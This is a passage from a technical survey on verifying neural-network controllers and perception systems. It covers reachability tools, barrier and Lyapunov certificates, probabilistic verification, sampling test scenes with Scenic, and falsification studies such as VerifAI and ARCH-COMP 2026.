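Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 instances from the 2025 competition and report that it solved ten, compared with eight for CORA. But the requirement is false in four of the instances, and they counted those as solved if the tool computed a reachable set. Of the eight true requirements, CLIPPER proved six and CORA proved the same ones except attitude control. Neither tool proved the requirement for the quadrotor or for spacecraft docking.

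CLIPPER's advantage over mixed-integer tools such as OVERTVerify is much clearer. On adaptive cruise control, CLIPPER took 0.5 seconds and OVERTVerify took 111 seconds. On the unicycle, CLIPPER took 79 seconds and OVERTVerify took more than four and a half hours. CORA was faster than CLIPPER on the unicycle (13 seconds) and on both navigation controllers, whose motion rotates the reachable set. Akinwande and colleagues attribute this to the wrapping effect, since CLIPPER reports its sets as boxes.

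With the number of pieces fixed, splitting in later cycles reduced the volume of the final set by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7 on the unicycle and attitude control, compared with splitting only the starting states. It also took 15% to 25% longer.

These results can't be compared with the competition table because Akinwande and colleagues replaced the continuous motion with Euler's method, which assumes that rates of change stay constant during each time step. The single pendulum meets its requirement in continuous time but violates it under this approximation. CORA failed to verify the discretised quadrotor but verified the continuous version in 2026. A proof about the discretised equations therefore may not apply to the continuous system.

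### Certificates that cover all time

Even a perfect enclosure covers only the time for which the verifier computes it. A certificate function, like an inductive invariant in model checking, can cover all future time with a check of a single step. Let g(x) be the state one cycle after state x, with the network's reaction included.

A barrier function B proves safety if it meets these conditions:

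- B(x) ≥ 0 for every starting state.
- B(x) < 0 for every unsafe state.
- B(g(x)) ≥ (1 − α)·B(x) whenever B(x) ≥ 0, for some fixed α between 0 and 1.

If B is at least 0 now, it is also at least 0 after the next cycle, and so on forever. The system therefore never reaches an unsafe state.

In the small braking example, suppose the car must never drop below its target speed, so states with x1 < 0 are unsafe. The function B = x1 − |x2| proves safety for all time. It is at least 0.8 at the start and negative in every unsafe state. Whenever B ≥ 0, both ReLUs are on, so x1, x2 and B all halve, and B never becomes negative. Splitting the starting range would have taken thousands of pieces for just ten cycles. The simpler function B = x1 fails because the state x1 = 0, x2 = 0.1 leads to x1 = −0.025.

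A Lyapunov function V proves stability, meaning that the system settles at a target state. It must be 0 at the target and positive everywhere else, and it must shrink in every cycle:

V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x), for some κ between 0 and 1

In the example, V = x1 works with κ = 0.5 in the region where B ≥ 0 and x1 ≤ 1.1. The system can't leave this region, so the excess speed tends to zero from anywhere in it.

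For realistic systems, V is often a neural network itself. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how to check it with α,β-CROWN. A practical difficulty is that the verifier only accepts boxes of states, while the Lyapunov condition usually holds only in a region with a more complicated shape, such as all states with V(x) < ρ. They therefore ask the verifier to prove, for every x in a box:

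(V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) and g(x) is in the box) or V(x) ≥ ρ

States outside the region satisfy the last part and need no further check. From a state inside the region, V decreases and the next state stays in the box, so the next state is also in the region. The condition combines the controller, the equations of motion and two copies of V in a single query.

In continuous time, the condition involves V's rate of change, so the verifier also has to bound V's gradient. α,β-CROWN does this by adding the gradient computation to the graph. The verifier must also check that the system can't leave the region through the sides of the box.

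At the target state, V is already 0 and can't shrink, so the condition holds with no margin and a loose bound can't prove it. Li and colleagues allow a small tolerance in discrete time. In continuous time, they leave out a small area around the target, so the proof shows that the system enters this area and stays there, not that it reaches the exact target.

The method can also account for disturbances such as wind. If V shrinks by a fraction κ per cycle but a disturbance can add at most ν to it, then V stays at or below ρ as long as ν ≤ κ·ρ.

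Li and colleagues demonstrate the query on the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard test system with only two state variables. α,β-CROWN with complete clipping took 22 hours on a two-dimensional quadrotor with six state variables (two positions, a tilt angle and their rates of change). CORA took 33 seconds to complete a proof for a quadrotor with twelve state variables, but the proof covered only five seconds of flight from a small set of starting states.

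A failed check doesn't show that the controller is unsafe or unstable, since another certificate might work. Developers can use the counterexample to train a new V or adjust the controller.

### Neural certificates for hardware

Neural certificates can also help verify digital circuits that contain no neural network. *Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024) uses them for properties such as "every request eventually gets an answer". A violation of this property is an infinite execution, so simulating a finite number of steps cannot rule one out.

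The method adds a small automaton that detects violations and marks certain states, such as those where a request is still waiting. A violating execution would visit marked states infinitely often. The method then searches for a ranking function that never increases and that decreases at every step from a marked state. Its values can't decrease forever, so no execution can visit marked states infinitely often. If a circuit answers each request when a timer counts down from 7 to 0, the timer's value is such a function.

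A neural network learns the ranking function from random executions of the circuit. The tool then converts the network's numbers to fixed precision, and an SMT solver checks both conditions for every possible step. If the network has learned the wrong function, the check fails, so poor training can't produce a false proof. The check also fails if the circuit violates the property, because then no valid ranking function exists. A failed check therefore doesn't by itself reveal a violation.

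The method solved on average 60% more problems than the academic model checker ABC, 34% more than nuXmv and 11% more than the leading commercial tool, on 194 hardware problems and for time limits below five hours. Giacobbe and colleagues ran this comparison themselves, but the results are strong for a prototype competing with mature tools. The SMT check also means we don't have to trust the training.

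### Contracts and cameras

The controllers in ARCH-COMP receive exact values for position and speed. A car with a camera has to estimate them from images, which adds a much larger network to the control loop. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes building and verifying one faithful model of the complete system as generally intractable. It recommends contracts between the components instead. For example, a perception component might guarantee a maximum error, and a planner might guarantee safe behaviour as long as the error stays within that limit.

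The pedestrian detector has no specification in terms of pixels, but we can work out from the loop how accurate it has to be. The two-mode car brakes at 50 metres and needs 40 to stop. Suppose it measures the distance every 0.1 seconds and travels 2 metres between readings. If the detector never overestimates the distance by more than 8 metres, the car is more than 42 metres away at the last reading above 50 metres. It travels 2 metres before the next reading, when it brakes, so it still has more than the 40 metres it needs to stop.

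*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) calls this kind of description a perception contract. The contract must allow every output that the real detector can produce, at least in a relevant subset of the possible environments, and the loop must stay safe when the contract replaces the detector. In the example, the calculation with 8 metres checks this second condition. Earlier researchers built such contracts from data for lane keeping and automated landing, and used them to prove, for example, that a car stays in its lane.

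The first condition is much harder to establish. Testing can show that the detector's error stayed within 8 metres on all the images tested, but not that it will do so on every image in fog or at night. The proof therefore relies on an assumption about the detector that is supported only by testing. This is still better than having no specification, because engineers know which error to measure and how large it is allowed to be.

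Another option is to model the camera. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses a learned surrogate that produces the observations for a given state. Extra inputs, called latents, represent variation in what the camera might see. The verifier divides the starting states into cells, searches each one for failures by simulation, and then computes sets that contain the observations, the controller's actions and the resulting states in turn. The image generators in VNN-COMP apply a similar idea to a single image. The proof covers every observation the surrogate can produce from the chosen range of latents. It doesn't apply if a real camera records something else, such as glare that the training data didn't contain.

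## How can an engine compute probabilities and sample test inputs?

A pedestrian can step onto the road so close to the braking car that no controller could stop it in time. If the environment model allows this, a verifier will report a possible crash for every controller. To compare two controllers, an engineer needs to know how likely a crash is with each.

Some classifier failures are just as unavoidable, because a classifier has to change its answer somewhere, and a tiny change to an input near that boundary is enough to flip the answer. Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani (2024), in *Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration*, point out that no classifier can be robust everywhere if even a small share of its inputs fall near the boundary. They instead check whether a requirement holds with at least a chosen probability. The engineer must then supply a probability distribution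 over the inputs, not only their ranges.

### A mixed example

Suppose a switch b sets the limit on the small network's output. If b is on, y must not exceed 1.5. If b is off, the limit is 2.5. The inputs x1 and x2 are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. With b on, we can find the violations separately for each activation pattern:

| ReLUs that are on | y | Inputs with y > 1.5 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
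| Both | 2·x1 | x1 > 0.75, with x2 between −x1 and x1 | 7/16 |
| Only the first | x1 + x2 | triangle with corners (0.5, 1), (0.75, 0.75) and (1, 1) | 1/16 |
| Only the second | x1 − x2 | triangle with corners (0.5, −1), (0.75, −0.75) and (1, −1) | 1/16 |
| Neither | 0 | none | 0 |

The areas add up to 9/16. The input square has area 4, so the probability of a violation with b on is 9/64, or about 14%. With b off it is 0, because y never exceeds 2. If b is on half the time, regardless of the inputs, the overall probability is 9/128, or about 7%. An SMT solver would return only one violation, such as x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 with b on.

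### Weighted model integration

This calculation is an example of weighted model integration. Morettin and colleagues define it for a formula Δ with Boolean and real variables and a weight function w:

WMI(Δ, w) = Σ over μ of ∫ over μ of w_μ(x) dx

Each μ is an assignment of true or false to the Boolean variables and inequalities of Δ that satisfies the formula and is possible over the reals. It fixes which inequalities hold, so it leaves a convex region of values for x. The function w_μ gives the weight of each point in that region. The probability of an event Γ, given Δ, is then a ratio:

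P(Γ given Δ) = WMI(Γ and Δ, w) / WMI(Δ, w)

With a weight of 1 everywhere, the violations in the example have an integral of 9/16. The whole input square has an integral of 4 for each setting of b, or 8 in total, so the probability of a violation is again 9/128. Changing the weight to 1 + x1 makes large values of x1 more likely and raises the probability to 25/192, or about 13%. The failure rate almost doubles with the same network, so a computed probability is only as accurate as the input distribution it assumes.

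If all the variables are Boolean, the integral disappears and the formula computes a weighted model count. FourierSMT, the optimiser that searches by adding and removing noise, uses a special case of this. Cen and colleagues give each variable its own probability of being true and compute how likely a constraint is to hold.

Morettin and colleagues used weighted model integration to measure two problems that accuracy alone would not have revealed. The first was in a small network that predicts whether a person earns more than $35,000 a year from hours worked, hourly wage and experience. The network had two hidden layers of eight neurons and was about 90% accurate. Raising any input should never lower the prediction, but for one input, the network broke this rule in about 20% of the input space. The second problem was in a network trained on data in which women earned less. It became more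 discriminatory as its accuracy improved, although sex was not one of its inputs.

Exact integration is slow because there can be a region for every activation pattern, and computing the volume of each region is itself hard. In a second experiment, Morettin and colleagues used a network with 96 ReLUs and only three inputs. For each of 100 test points, they checked whether a nearby input had more than a 10% chance of getting a different prediction. With the largest neighbourhood, 72 points were robust to every change. An ordinary verifier would have rejected the other 28, but the chance was below 10% for 16 of them and higher for 12.

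The 12 failing points took 5,067 seconds each on average. The average fell to 2,744 seconds when the tool divided the problem into at most 16 parts and stopped as soon as the total probability passed 10%. For comparison, the best VNN-COMP tools usually answer yes-or-no questions about the larger ACAS Xu networks in a few seconds.

### Branch and bound with probabilities

An engineer often needs to know only whether the failure probability is below some threshold. Branch and bound can answer this without computing the exact probability. The verifier divides the input box into cells and bounds the output in each one. Every input in a cell is safe if the upper bound is within the output's safety limit, and every input causes a violation if the lower bound is above it. The verifier totals the probabilities of the safe and violating cells separately, then splits the cells it couldn't settle.

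For the small network with b on, we can start with 16 square cells of width 0.5. Simple bounds on the two ReLUs show that the 12 cells with x1 ≤ 0.5 are safe. We then divide each of the other four into quarters:

| Round | Safe | Violation | Undecided | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 64/64 | 0% to 100% |
| Cells of width 0.5 | 48/64 | 0 | 16/64 | 0% to 25% |
| Undecided cells divided again | 52/64 | 8/64 | 4/64 | 12.5% to 18.75% |

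If the requirement allows violations in 20% of cases, the verifier can stop here. It has proved that the probability lies between the two values, with no statistical uncertainty, provided that the inputs follow the assumed distribution.

The probability of a box is easy to compute when the inputs are independent, because it is the product of the probabilities of each input's interval. FairSquare, an earlier fairness verifier that Morettin and colleagues discuss, uses boxes for this reason. But splitting the input space into boxes, like other kinds of input splitting, only works for networks with few inputs. Splitting on neurons avoids this problem, but the engine must then compute the volumes of general convex regions again.

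It is hard to tell how much the tools for such questions have improved, partly because VNN-COMP doesn't test them.

### Counting solutions with random constraints

When every variable is Boolean and every assignment is equally likely, computing a probability means counting the satisfying assignments. Exact counting is #P-complete, and *Approximating Pareto Frontiers in Stochastic Multi-Objective Optimization via Hashing and Randomization* (2026) notes that researchers believe #P goes beyond NP. Trying random assignments doesn't help when solutions are rare. If one assignment in 2⁵⁰ satisfies the formula, a million attempts will almost certainly find none.

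Approximate counters divide the solutions at random into cells of similar size and count only one cell:

1. The counter picks a random subset of the variables and requires an odd or an even number of them to be true, choosing between odd and even at random. This is called an XOR constraint, and it removes about half of the solutions.
2. It adds more XOR constraints until few enough solutions remain for a SAT solver to list. After each solution, it adds a clause that excludes it, so the solver has to find a new one.
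3. If m solutions remain after k constraints, the estimate is m × 2ᵏ.
4. It repeats the procedure with new random constraints and takes the median of the estimates.

The formula (x1 or x2 or x3 or x4) has 15 solutions. If the first constraint requires exactly one of x1 and x3 to be true, 8 solutions remain and the estimate is 16. If it requires x1 and x3 to be equal, 7 remain and the estimate is 14.

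The method works because each solution survives a constraint with probability one half, and any two solutions survive independently of each other. For N solutions and k constraints, the average number of survivors is N/2ᵏ, and the variance is no larger than this average. If we expect 50 survivors, the standard deviation is at most about 7.

The user chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

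N/(1 + ε) ≤ estimate ≤ (1 + ε)·N

Researchers often use ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2. For a formula with a million solutions, the estimate then lies between about 556,000 and 1.8 million in at least 80% of runs. This probability comes from the counter's own random choices, so running it longer can make δ as small as we like.

XOR constraints on many variables are hard for SAT solvers. Constraints on fewer variables are easier, but *Algebraic Diversity of Switching Functions* (2026) notes that they give a weaker bound on the error.

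### Counting and volume for mixed formulas

*Approximate SMT Counting Beyond Discrete Domains* (Shaw and Meel, 2025) extends this method to formulas with both discrete and continuous variables. The paper's tool, pact, counts the assignments to chosen discrete variables for which some values of the other variables satisfy the formula. It applies the XOR constraints to the bits of the discrete variables and uses the SMT solver cvc5 to list solutions. With ε = 0.8, it stops adding constraints once fewer than about 73 solutions remain.

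Shaw and Meel tested pact on 3,119 problems from a public collection, with one hour and one processor core for each. It solved 456, while an earlier tool solved 83. They also tried two other kinds of random constraint, which work on whole numbers instead of single bits. Pact needs fewer of these, but they involve multiplication, and it solved only 40 problems with one kind and 33 with the other. On 64 problems where the exact count was known, the average error was 3% and the largest was 26%, within the 80% allowed.

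The overall result is weak evidence about continuous variables, because only 207 of the problems contained real or floating-point numbers. On those, pact solved 155 and the earlier tool solved 71. This is a clear improvement, but only by a factor of about two, compared with more than five across all the problems.

Counting discrete assignments also doesn't give the probability of a violation. In our example, pact would count the settings of b for which some input breaks the limit. That count is one out of two, but it doesn't measure how many inputs break the limit, which requires the volume of the violating region.

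*Efficient Volume Computation for SMT Formulas* (Shaw, Sarkar and Meel, 2025) estimates this volume for formulas made of linear inequalities. Its tool, ttc, covers the region with convex pieces that may overlap. In the paper's example, two squares with an area of 400 each overlap in an area of 100. If ttc samples one point per 10 units of area, it places about 40 points in the first square. It then deletes the roughly 10 points that also lie in the second square and adds about 40 new points there. About 70 points remain, which gives the correct total area of 700.

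Allowing pieces to overlap can save a lot of work. For one formula, an older method that had to keep pieces separate turned seven overlapping pieces into 20,595. With an hour per problem, ttc solved 1,112 of 1,131 problems, while the best older tool solved 145. But Shaw and colleagues generated all of these problems from simple shapes, in up to 34 dimensions. They left out a standard public collection because it contains extremely thin regions that the older tools wrongly treat as having no volume. The tests also included no neural networks, where every activation pattern can add another piece.

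In theory, ttc has the same kind of guarantee as pact, but the program doesn't, because it takes shortcuts that the proof doesn't cover. For example, the theory requires about 4 trillion random-walk steps to sample a point from a 20-dimensional region, and ttc takes 20. Shaw and colleagues acknowledge this, and the measured errors were small, with a median of 6% and a maximum of 39% at ε = 0.8. These errors are test evidence, so a safety argument can't treat them as a proven bound.

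### Statistical guarantees for large networks

All of these methods need the network as a formula or in a form that a verifier can bound. For a large network, the simplest alternative is to run it on random inputs. If the violation probability is p, the chance of seeing no violation in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. After 2,995 tests without a violation, we can say with 95% confidence that p is below 0.1%. This works for a network of any size, but showing that p is below one in a billion would take about 3 billion tests.

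Conformal prediction answers a slightly different question. Instead of estimating how often a fixed limit is broken, it finds a limit that a new case will rarely break. The engineer runs the system on n calibration cases, gives each a numerical score, and sorts the scores. The limit is the k-th smallest score, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up

With 99 calibration cases and ε = 0.05, the limit is the 95th smallest calibration score. The only assumption is that the new case and the calibration cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it is within the limit with probability at least 95%.

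For uniform inputs to the small network, this limit would typically be about 1.8. The true maximum is 2, so the limit does not hold for all inputs, and about one in 20 exceeds it.

The 95% is an average over all the calibration sets that the engineer might have collected. For a particular set of 99 independent cases, the true coverage has a 44% chance of being below 95% and a 2.5% chance of being below 90%. Setting the limit at the 98th smallest score instead lowers the 44% to about 4%. About 96% of calibration sets then give a limit that at least 95% of new cases stay within.

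Engineers could use a conformal limit to support the contract for the pedestrian detector, which must not overestimate the distance by more than 8 metres. Images from the same drive resemble one another, so each drive should count as one case, scored by its largest overestimate. If the conformal limit from 99 drives is below 8 metres, a new drive under the same conditions meets the contract with probability at least 95%. The result doesn't cover a new city, the first foggy day, or an attacker who chooses the worst input.

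### Uncertain transition probabilities

Other road users react over time, so one distribution over inputs isn't enough to describe them. *Reasoning with Probabilities* (2026) describes probabilistic model checking, which adds probabilities and open choices to the states and transitions of ordinary model checking. The standard model is a Markov decision process, in which a controller chooses an action in each state and the action determines the probabilities of the next states.

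Engineers have to estimate these probabilities from data, so they know them only roughly. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* suggests convex Markov decision processes, which replace each exact set of probabilities with a convex set of possible ones. The simplest version uses an interval for each probability.

Suppose the car is four car lengths from a crossing where a pedestrian is waiting. It covers two lengths per time step if it drives fast and one if it drives slowly. In each step, one of three things happens:

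| Pedestrian | Probability | Chance of a collision, fast | Chance of a collision, slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps out | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| Walks away | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps waiting | 0.90 to 0.98 | decided in the next step | decided in the next step |

The engine works backwards from the crossing, where the risk is 0. For each action, it finds the worst probabilities that the intervals allow. It gives every outcome its minimum probability, then assigns the remaining probability, starting with the most dangerous outcome. Here the resulting probabilities are 0.05 for stepping out, 0.01 for walking away and 0.94 for waiting.

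With one fast step to go, the risk is 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015. With two, it is 0.015 + 0.94 × 0.015, or about 2.9%. Four slow steps give about 0.37% by the same method. The engine can choose a different speed in each step, but driving slowly is best throughout. Driving slowly guarantees that the risk stays at or below 0.37% for every combination of probabilities within the intervals.

Algorithms can find the worst case for interval models in polynomial time, as long as the probabilities in one state don't restrict those in another. This assumption can make the result too pessimistic, because the worst case may combine a careless pedestrian in one step with a cautious one in the next. If the intervals contain the true probabilities with only 95% confidence, the conclusion also holds with only 95% confidence.

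The number of states is often a bigger problem than the uncertainty. The ten pedestrians from the hybrid automaton example have 59,049 combinations of modes. But if all ten behave alike, only the number of pedestrians in each mode matters, which leaves 66 combinations. Merging states in this way is called bisimulation minimisation, and *Reasoning with Probabilities* explains why it can greatly speed up probabilistic inference.

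### Sampling under constraints

An engine that can count solutions can also sample them. If we add random XOR constraints, list the solutions that remain and pick one at random, each solution of the original formula has nearly the same chance of being picked.

In the formula with 15 solutions, suppose one constraint compares x1 with x3 and another compares x2 with x4. These constraints divide the solutions into three cells of four and one cell of three. A sampler that picks a cell at random, then a solution at random within it, returns each solution in the larger cells with probability 1/16 and each solution in the smallest cell with probability 1/12. A perfectly uniform sampler would return every solution with probability 1/15. Practical samplers use larger cells, whose sizes differ proportionally less, and choose new constraints each time.

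Test scenes for a braking system shouldn't usually be uniform, however. Most should look like ordinary traffic, but the generator should still produce some unusual ones and not repeat itself. Control improvisation states these wishes precisely. Let I be the set of legal outputs, which satisfy the hard constraint, and let A be the legal outputs that also satisfy the soft constraint. The task is to find a distribution with these properties:

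- The output is always in I.
- The output is in A with probability at least 1 − ε.
- Each output in I has a probability between λ and ρ.

The upper limit ρ prevents the generator from returning the same few scenes, and the lower limit λ ensures that it doesn't leave any out. Suppose ten scenes are legal and four of them resemble recorded traffic. We want a realistic scene at least 80% of the time, and no single scene more than 25% of the time (ρ = 0.25). A generator can meet both requirements by giving each realistic scene a probability of 0.2 and each of the others 1/30. If we lower ρ to 0.15, the four realistic scenes can appear at most 60% of the time in total, so no generator can reach 80%.

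In general, a solution exists exactly when these conditions hold:

1/ρ ≤ size of I ≤ 1/λ

size of A ≥ (1 − ε)/ρ

number of outputs in I but not in A ≤ ε/λ

If λ is 0, the conditions that contain it disappear. The difficulty of control improvisation therefore depends on how hard it is to count strings. A deterministic finite automaton has a fixed set of states and one possible move per symbol from each state. If such an automaton describes each constraint, a program can count the accepted strings of a given length in polynomial time by adding up the counts for all possible next states. In a nondeterministic automaton, several paths can accept the same string, so this method can count some strings more than once, and exact counting becomes #P-hard.

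The problem is just as hard for Boolean formulas. If every legal output counts as realistic and λ is 0, a generator exists exactly when the formula has at least 1/ρ solutions. We could therefore count the solutions exactly by checking whether a generator exists for different values of ρ. Approximate counting and sampling with a SAT solver give an approximate generator, which is usually good enough for test data.

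### Scenic

Writing a traffic scene as a string or a Boolean formula is awkward. In Scenic, the language from the Berkeley group, an engineer writes a short program that describes how to build a scene. For example, the program might put the car at a random point on a road, place a pedestrian between 10 and 40 metres ahead, and choose the weather from a list with given probabilities. Scenic then sends the generated scene to a simulator, which produces the images.

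The program can also include requirements, such as a hard requirement that the pedestrian be visible to the camera. The basic method for enforcing them is rejection sampling, which generates a complete scene and discards it if it violates a requirement. If only one scene in a thousand passes, Scenic needs a thousand attempts on average for each scene it keeps. It can reduce this number by using the map to exclude positions that could never work, such as places too narrow for a car.

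A soft requirement has to hold with at least a given probability, such as 0.8. Scenic can achieve this by enforcing the requirement on each new scene with probability 0.8. If half of all scenes would meet the requirement without enforcement, 90% of the generated scenes meet it.

Scenic samples from the distribution that the program describes, restricted to scenes that meet the requirements. For example, in the small network with b on, requiring x1 ≥ 0 would double the violation probability from 9/64 to 9/32, because it removes half of the inputs and none of the violations. Unlike control improvisation, Scenic doesn't limit the probability of each scene. Such limits would make little sense for continuous positions, since any exact position has probability zero.

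Engineers therefore have to correct the results if their test scenes differ from real traffic. Suppose a braking system fails 10% of the time on icy roads and 1% of the time on dry roads. If half of the test scenes are icy and half are dry, it fails in 5.5% of the tests. If only 5% of real driving is on ice, it would fail 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.45% of the time on the road.

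## How can engines find failures and improve training?

Random testing finds rare failures slowly. If one scene in 10,000 ends in a crash, a tester needs 10,000 simulations on average to find a crash. Falsification usually needs fewer because it uses the result of each simulation to choose the next scene. Developers can then retrain the network on the failures. They can also use a verifier's bounds during training.

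### Measuring how close a run comes to failure

A simulation that only reports whether a requirement held gives no hint about where to look next. Engineers therefore write the requirement in signal temporal logic, a language for conditions on quantities that change over time. Each formula assigns a number called robustness to a run. It is positive if the run satisfies the requirement and negative if the run violates it. For "the distance always exceeds 5 metres", it is

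robustness = minimum over time of (distance − 5)

The car from the hybrid automaton example brakes 50 metres from an obstacle and slows down by 5 metres per second every second, so it needs v²/10 metres to stop from speed v. Suppose the detector reacts 0.2 seconds late. The car then stops 50 − 0.2v − v²/10 metres from the obstacle, and a search might run these three simulations:

| Run | Speed (m/s) | Closest distance (m) | Robustness |
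|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 14.0 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 20 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 21 | 1.7 | −3.3 |

The first two runs both satisfy the requirement, so a yes-or-no check can't distinguish them. But robustness falls from 9 to 1, so an optimiser raises the speed further and finds a counterexample on the third run.

More complicated requirements follow the same pattern. "Always" takes the minimum over time and "eventually" takes the maximum. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. The optimiser needs only this number, so it can work with a simulator whose equations nobody has written down. However, failing to find a violation does not prove that none exists.

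### Searching over scenes instead of pixels

*Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) describes a road scene by three numbers between 0 and 1: the sideways position of the car ahead, its distance from the camera and the brightness. A program turns each combination into a picture, so trying ten values of each number in every combination takes a thousand pictures. The same number of pictures would cover practically none of the possible combinations of the 1.8 million colour values in a camera image, and almost all of those combinations look like noise.

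Failures in this semantic feature space are also easier to use. An engineer who learns that a network misses cars in the middle of a dim road knows which pictures to collect. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) makes the related point that such failures could easily arise in the real world, unlike adversarial examples that change individual pixels.

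The search depends on the simulator, which has to produce a picture and a correct label for every point in the feature space. The label is available because the simulator placed the car in the scene. To test the whole braking system, the simulator also has to move the car in response to the controller and keep the distance in the picture consistent with the distance in the physics. Even then, the search can only find failures that involve the chosen features, so if rain isn't one of them, it won't find that the detector fails in rain.

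Dreossi and colleagues choose the sample points using sequences that fill a space more evenly than random numbers. To generate the Halton sequence, for example, they write 1, 2, 3 and so on in binary, reverse the digits and put them after the point. 6 is 110 in binary, which becomes 0.011, or 3/8. The sequence starts 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8, 3/8, so each new point falls into one of the larger remaining gaps. Other features use base 3, base 5 and so on.

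### The braking-system study

Dreossi and colleagues tested an emergency braking system modelled in Simulink, a simulation program. The system's radar measures distances up to 30 metres, and beyond that it relies on a camera and an image classifier to detect obstacles. The car starts up to 60 metres behind a stationary car, at up to 40 miles per hour, and must not hit it.

They divided the search into three stages:

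1. They replaced the classifier with one that is always right, and then with one that is always wrong. Neither version needs pictures, so only the starting speed and distance can vary. Simulations show which combinations lead to a collision in each version.
2. The combinations that are safe with the perfect classifier but unsafe with the wrong one form the region of uncertainty. The researchers generated pictures only for distances in this region and looked for those that the real classifier gets wrong.
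3. They ran the complete system with the misclassified pictures and the matching speeds and distances.

For the second stage, Dreossi and colleagues studied two image networks, AlexNet and Inception-v3. They classified 1,000 pictures with each and interpolated between the results to map where the network misses the car. On 300 random pictures, the map disagreed with AlexNet 8.7% of the time and with Inception-v3 17.3% of the time, so it showed where failures might be, but these still needed checking. AlexNet did well when the car was in one of the two lanes but often missed it in the middle of the road. They suggest that AlexNet's training data may have contained too few pictures of cars in that position.

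They then tested AlexNet in the full braking system:

| Starting speed (mph) | Starting distance (m) | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | −24.60 |
| 27 | 45 | −23.86 |
| 31 | 56 | −24.38 |
| 28 | 50 | 9.93 |
| 24 | 35 | 7.40 |
| 25 | 45 | 7.67 |

The first three rows are collisions, and in all three the picture shows a car in the middle of a dim road. Robustness here is the smallest distance, so the simulated car apparently continues through the obstacle. The other three rows are candidates that turned out to be harmless.

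The researchers also checked that the misclassification caused the crashes. They kept the speed and distance the same but moved the car in the picture to one side, where AlexNet recognises it. Robustness rose from −23.86 to 9.09 in one case and from −24.38 to 12.41 in the other, which means the braking system avoided both collisions.

A classifier error doesn't always change how the system behaves. Inception-v3 misclassified one isolated picture among others that it classified correctly, but the car in that picture was 4.88 metres away, a distance at which the system uses radar, so the error had no effect. A test of the classifier alone would have counted it as a failure.

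In a second study, the same researchers trained a small network to detect cows on the road in a driving simulator. It reached 95% accuracy on validation images. They varied the cow's position, its rotation and the amount of red in the picture, and found a cluster of misclassified images and a single misclassified image outside it. Most of the misclassified images they tried led to a collision. This time they searched the complete system directly, without the optimistic and pessimistic versions.

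Dividing the search keeps pictures out of the first stage and filters out harmless errors. But Dreossi and colleagues don't compare the divided search with a direct search of the same system, so we can't tell how many simulations it saves. They also had to work out by hand how a distance in the simulation corresponds to a position in the picture.

The region of uncertainty could also miss some dangerous states, because an always-wrong classifier isn't necessarily the worst one. In some systems, a detector that alternates between right and wrong answers might make a controller brake and release repeatedly, which could be worse than never braking. Missing such a state during falsification only means missing a failure. But Dreossi and colleagues propose using the same division for proofs, and a proof would have to rule such cases out.

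### VerifAI and its industrial uses

*VERIFAI* (2019) describes the Berkeley group's toolkit for running this kind of search on other systems. The engineer defines the features by giving a range for each or by writing a Scenic program. VerifAI picks a point in the feature space, runs the simulation, and checks the run against the requirement. It uses the result to choose the next point and records violations in an error table. Its search methods range from random sampling to global optimisation.

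The Berkeley group and industrial partners applied VerifAI to TaxiNet, a system that uses a neural network to steer an aircraft along a taxiway. VerifAI searched an existing version for failures. The researchers used the results to diagnose the causes, then retrained the network on data chosen to address them.

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) extends the method from simulation to a real car. A crash in simulation might not happen on the road, because the simulator's tyres may grip differently or the network may respond differently to simulated pedestrians than to real ones. Repeating selected scenes on a test track shows which simulated results hold in reality, and a good search saves track time by selecting scenes worth repeating.

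### The 2026 falsification competition

ARCH-COMP also has a category for falsification. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of eight tools on models that include an automatic gearbox, a pacemaker and two neural controllers. Each tool had ten trials per requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations per trial. Where their checking software allowed it, the organisers reran the submitted inputs to confirm that they violated the requirement.

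The table gives the number of successful trials out of ten and, in brackets, the average number of simulations in those trials. The first four requirements concern the gearbox model, whose inputs are the throttle and the brake.

| Requirement | Random testing | CRLFal | ForeSee | GLLMPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed stays below 120 for 20 seconds | 0 | 10 (31) | 8 (473) | 10 (1) |
| Engine stays below 4,750 rpm for 10 seconds | 10 (19) | 10 (21) | 7 (52) | 10 (1) |
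| After a change into fourth gear, the car stays in it for 2.5 seconds | 10 (48) | 10 (23) | 10 (40) | 10 (161) |
| If the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds, speed stays below 50 for the first 8 | 10 (472) | 10 (53) | 10 (252) | 9 (317) |
| A neural controller brings a floating magnet back to its target in time | 10 (277) | no result | 10 (127) | 10 (158) |

CRLFal, new this year, uses reinforcement learning to choose the inputs step by step during a run. After each step, it gets a reward that reflects how much the current behaviour contributes to a violation. Ordinary robustness gives one number for the whole run, so it contains less information about which steps contributed.

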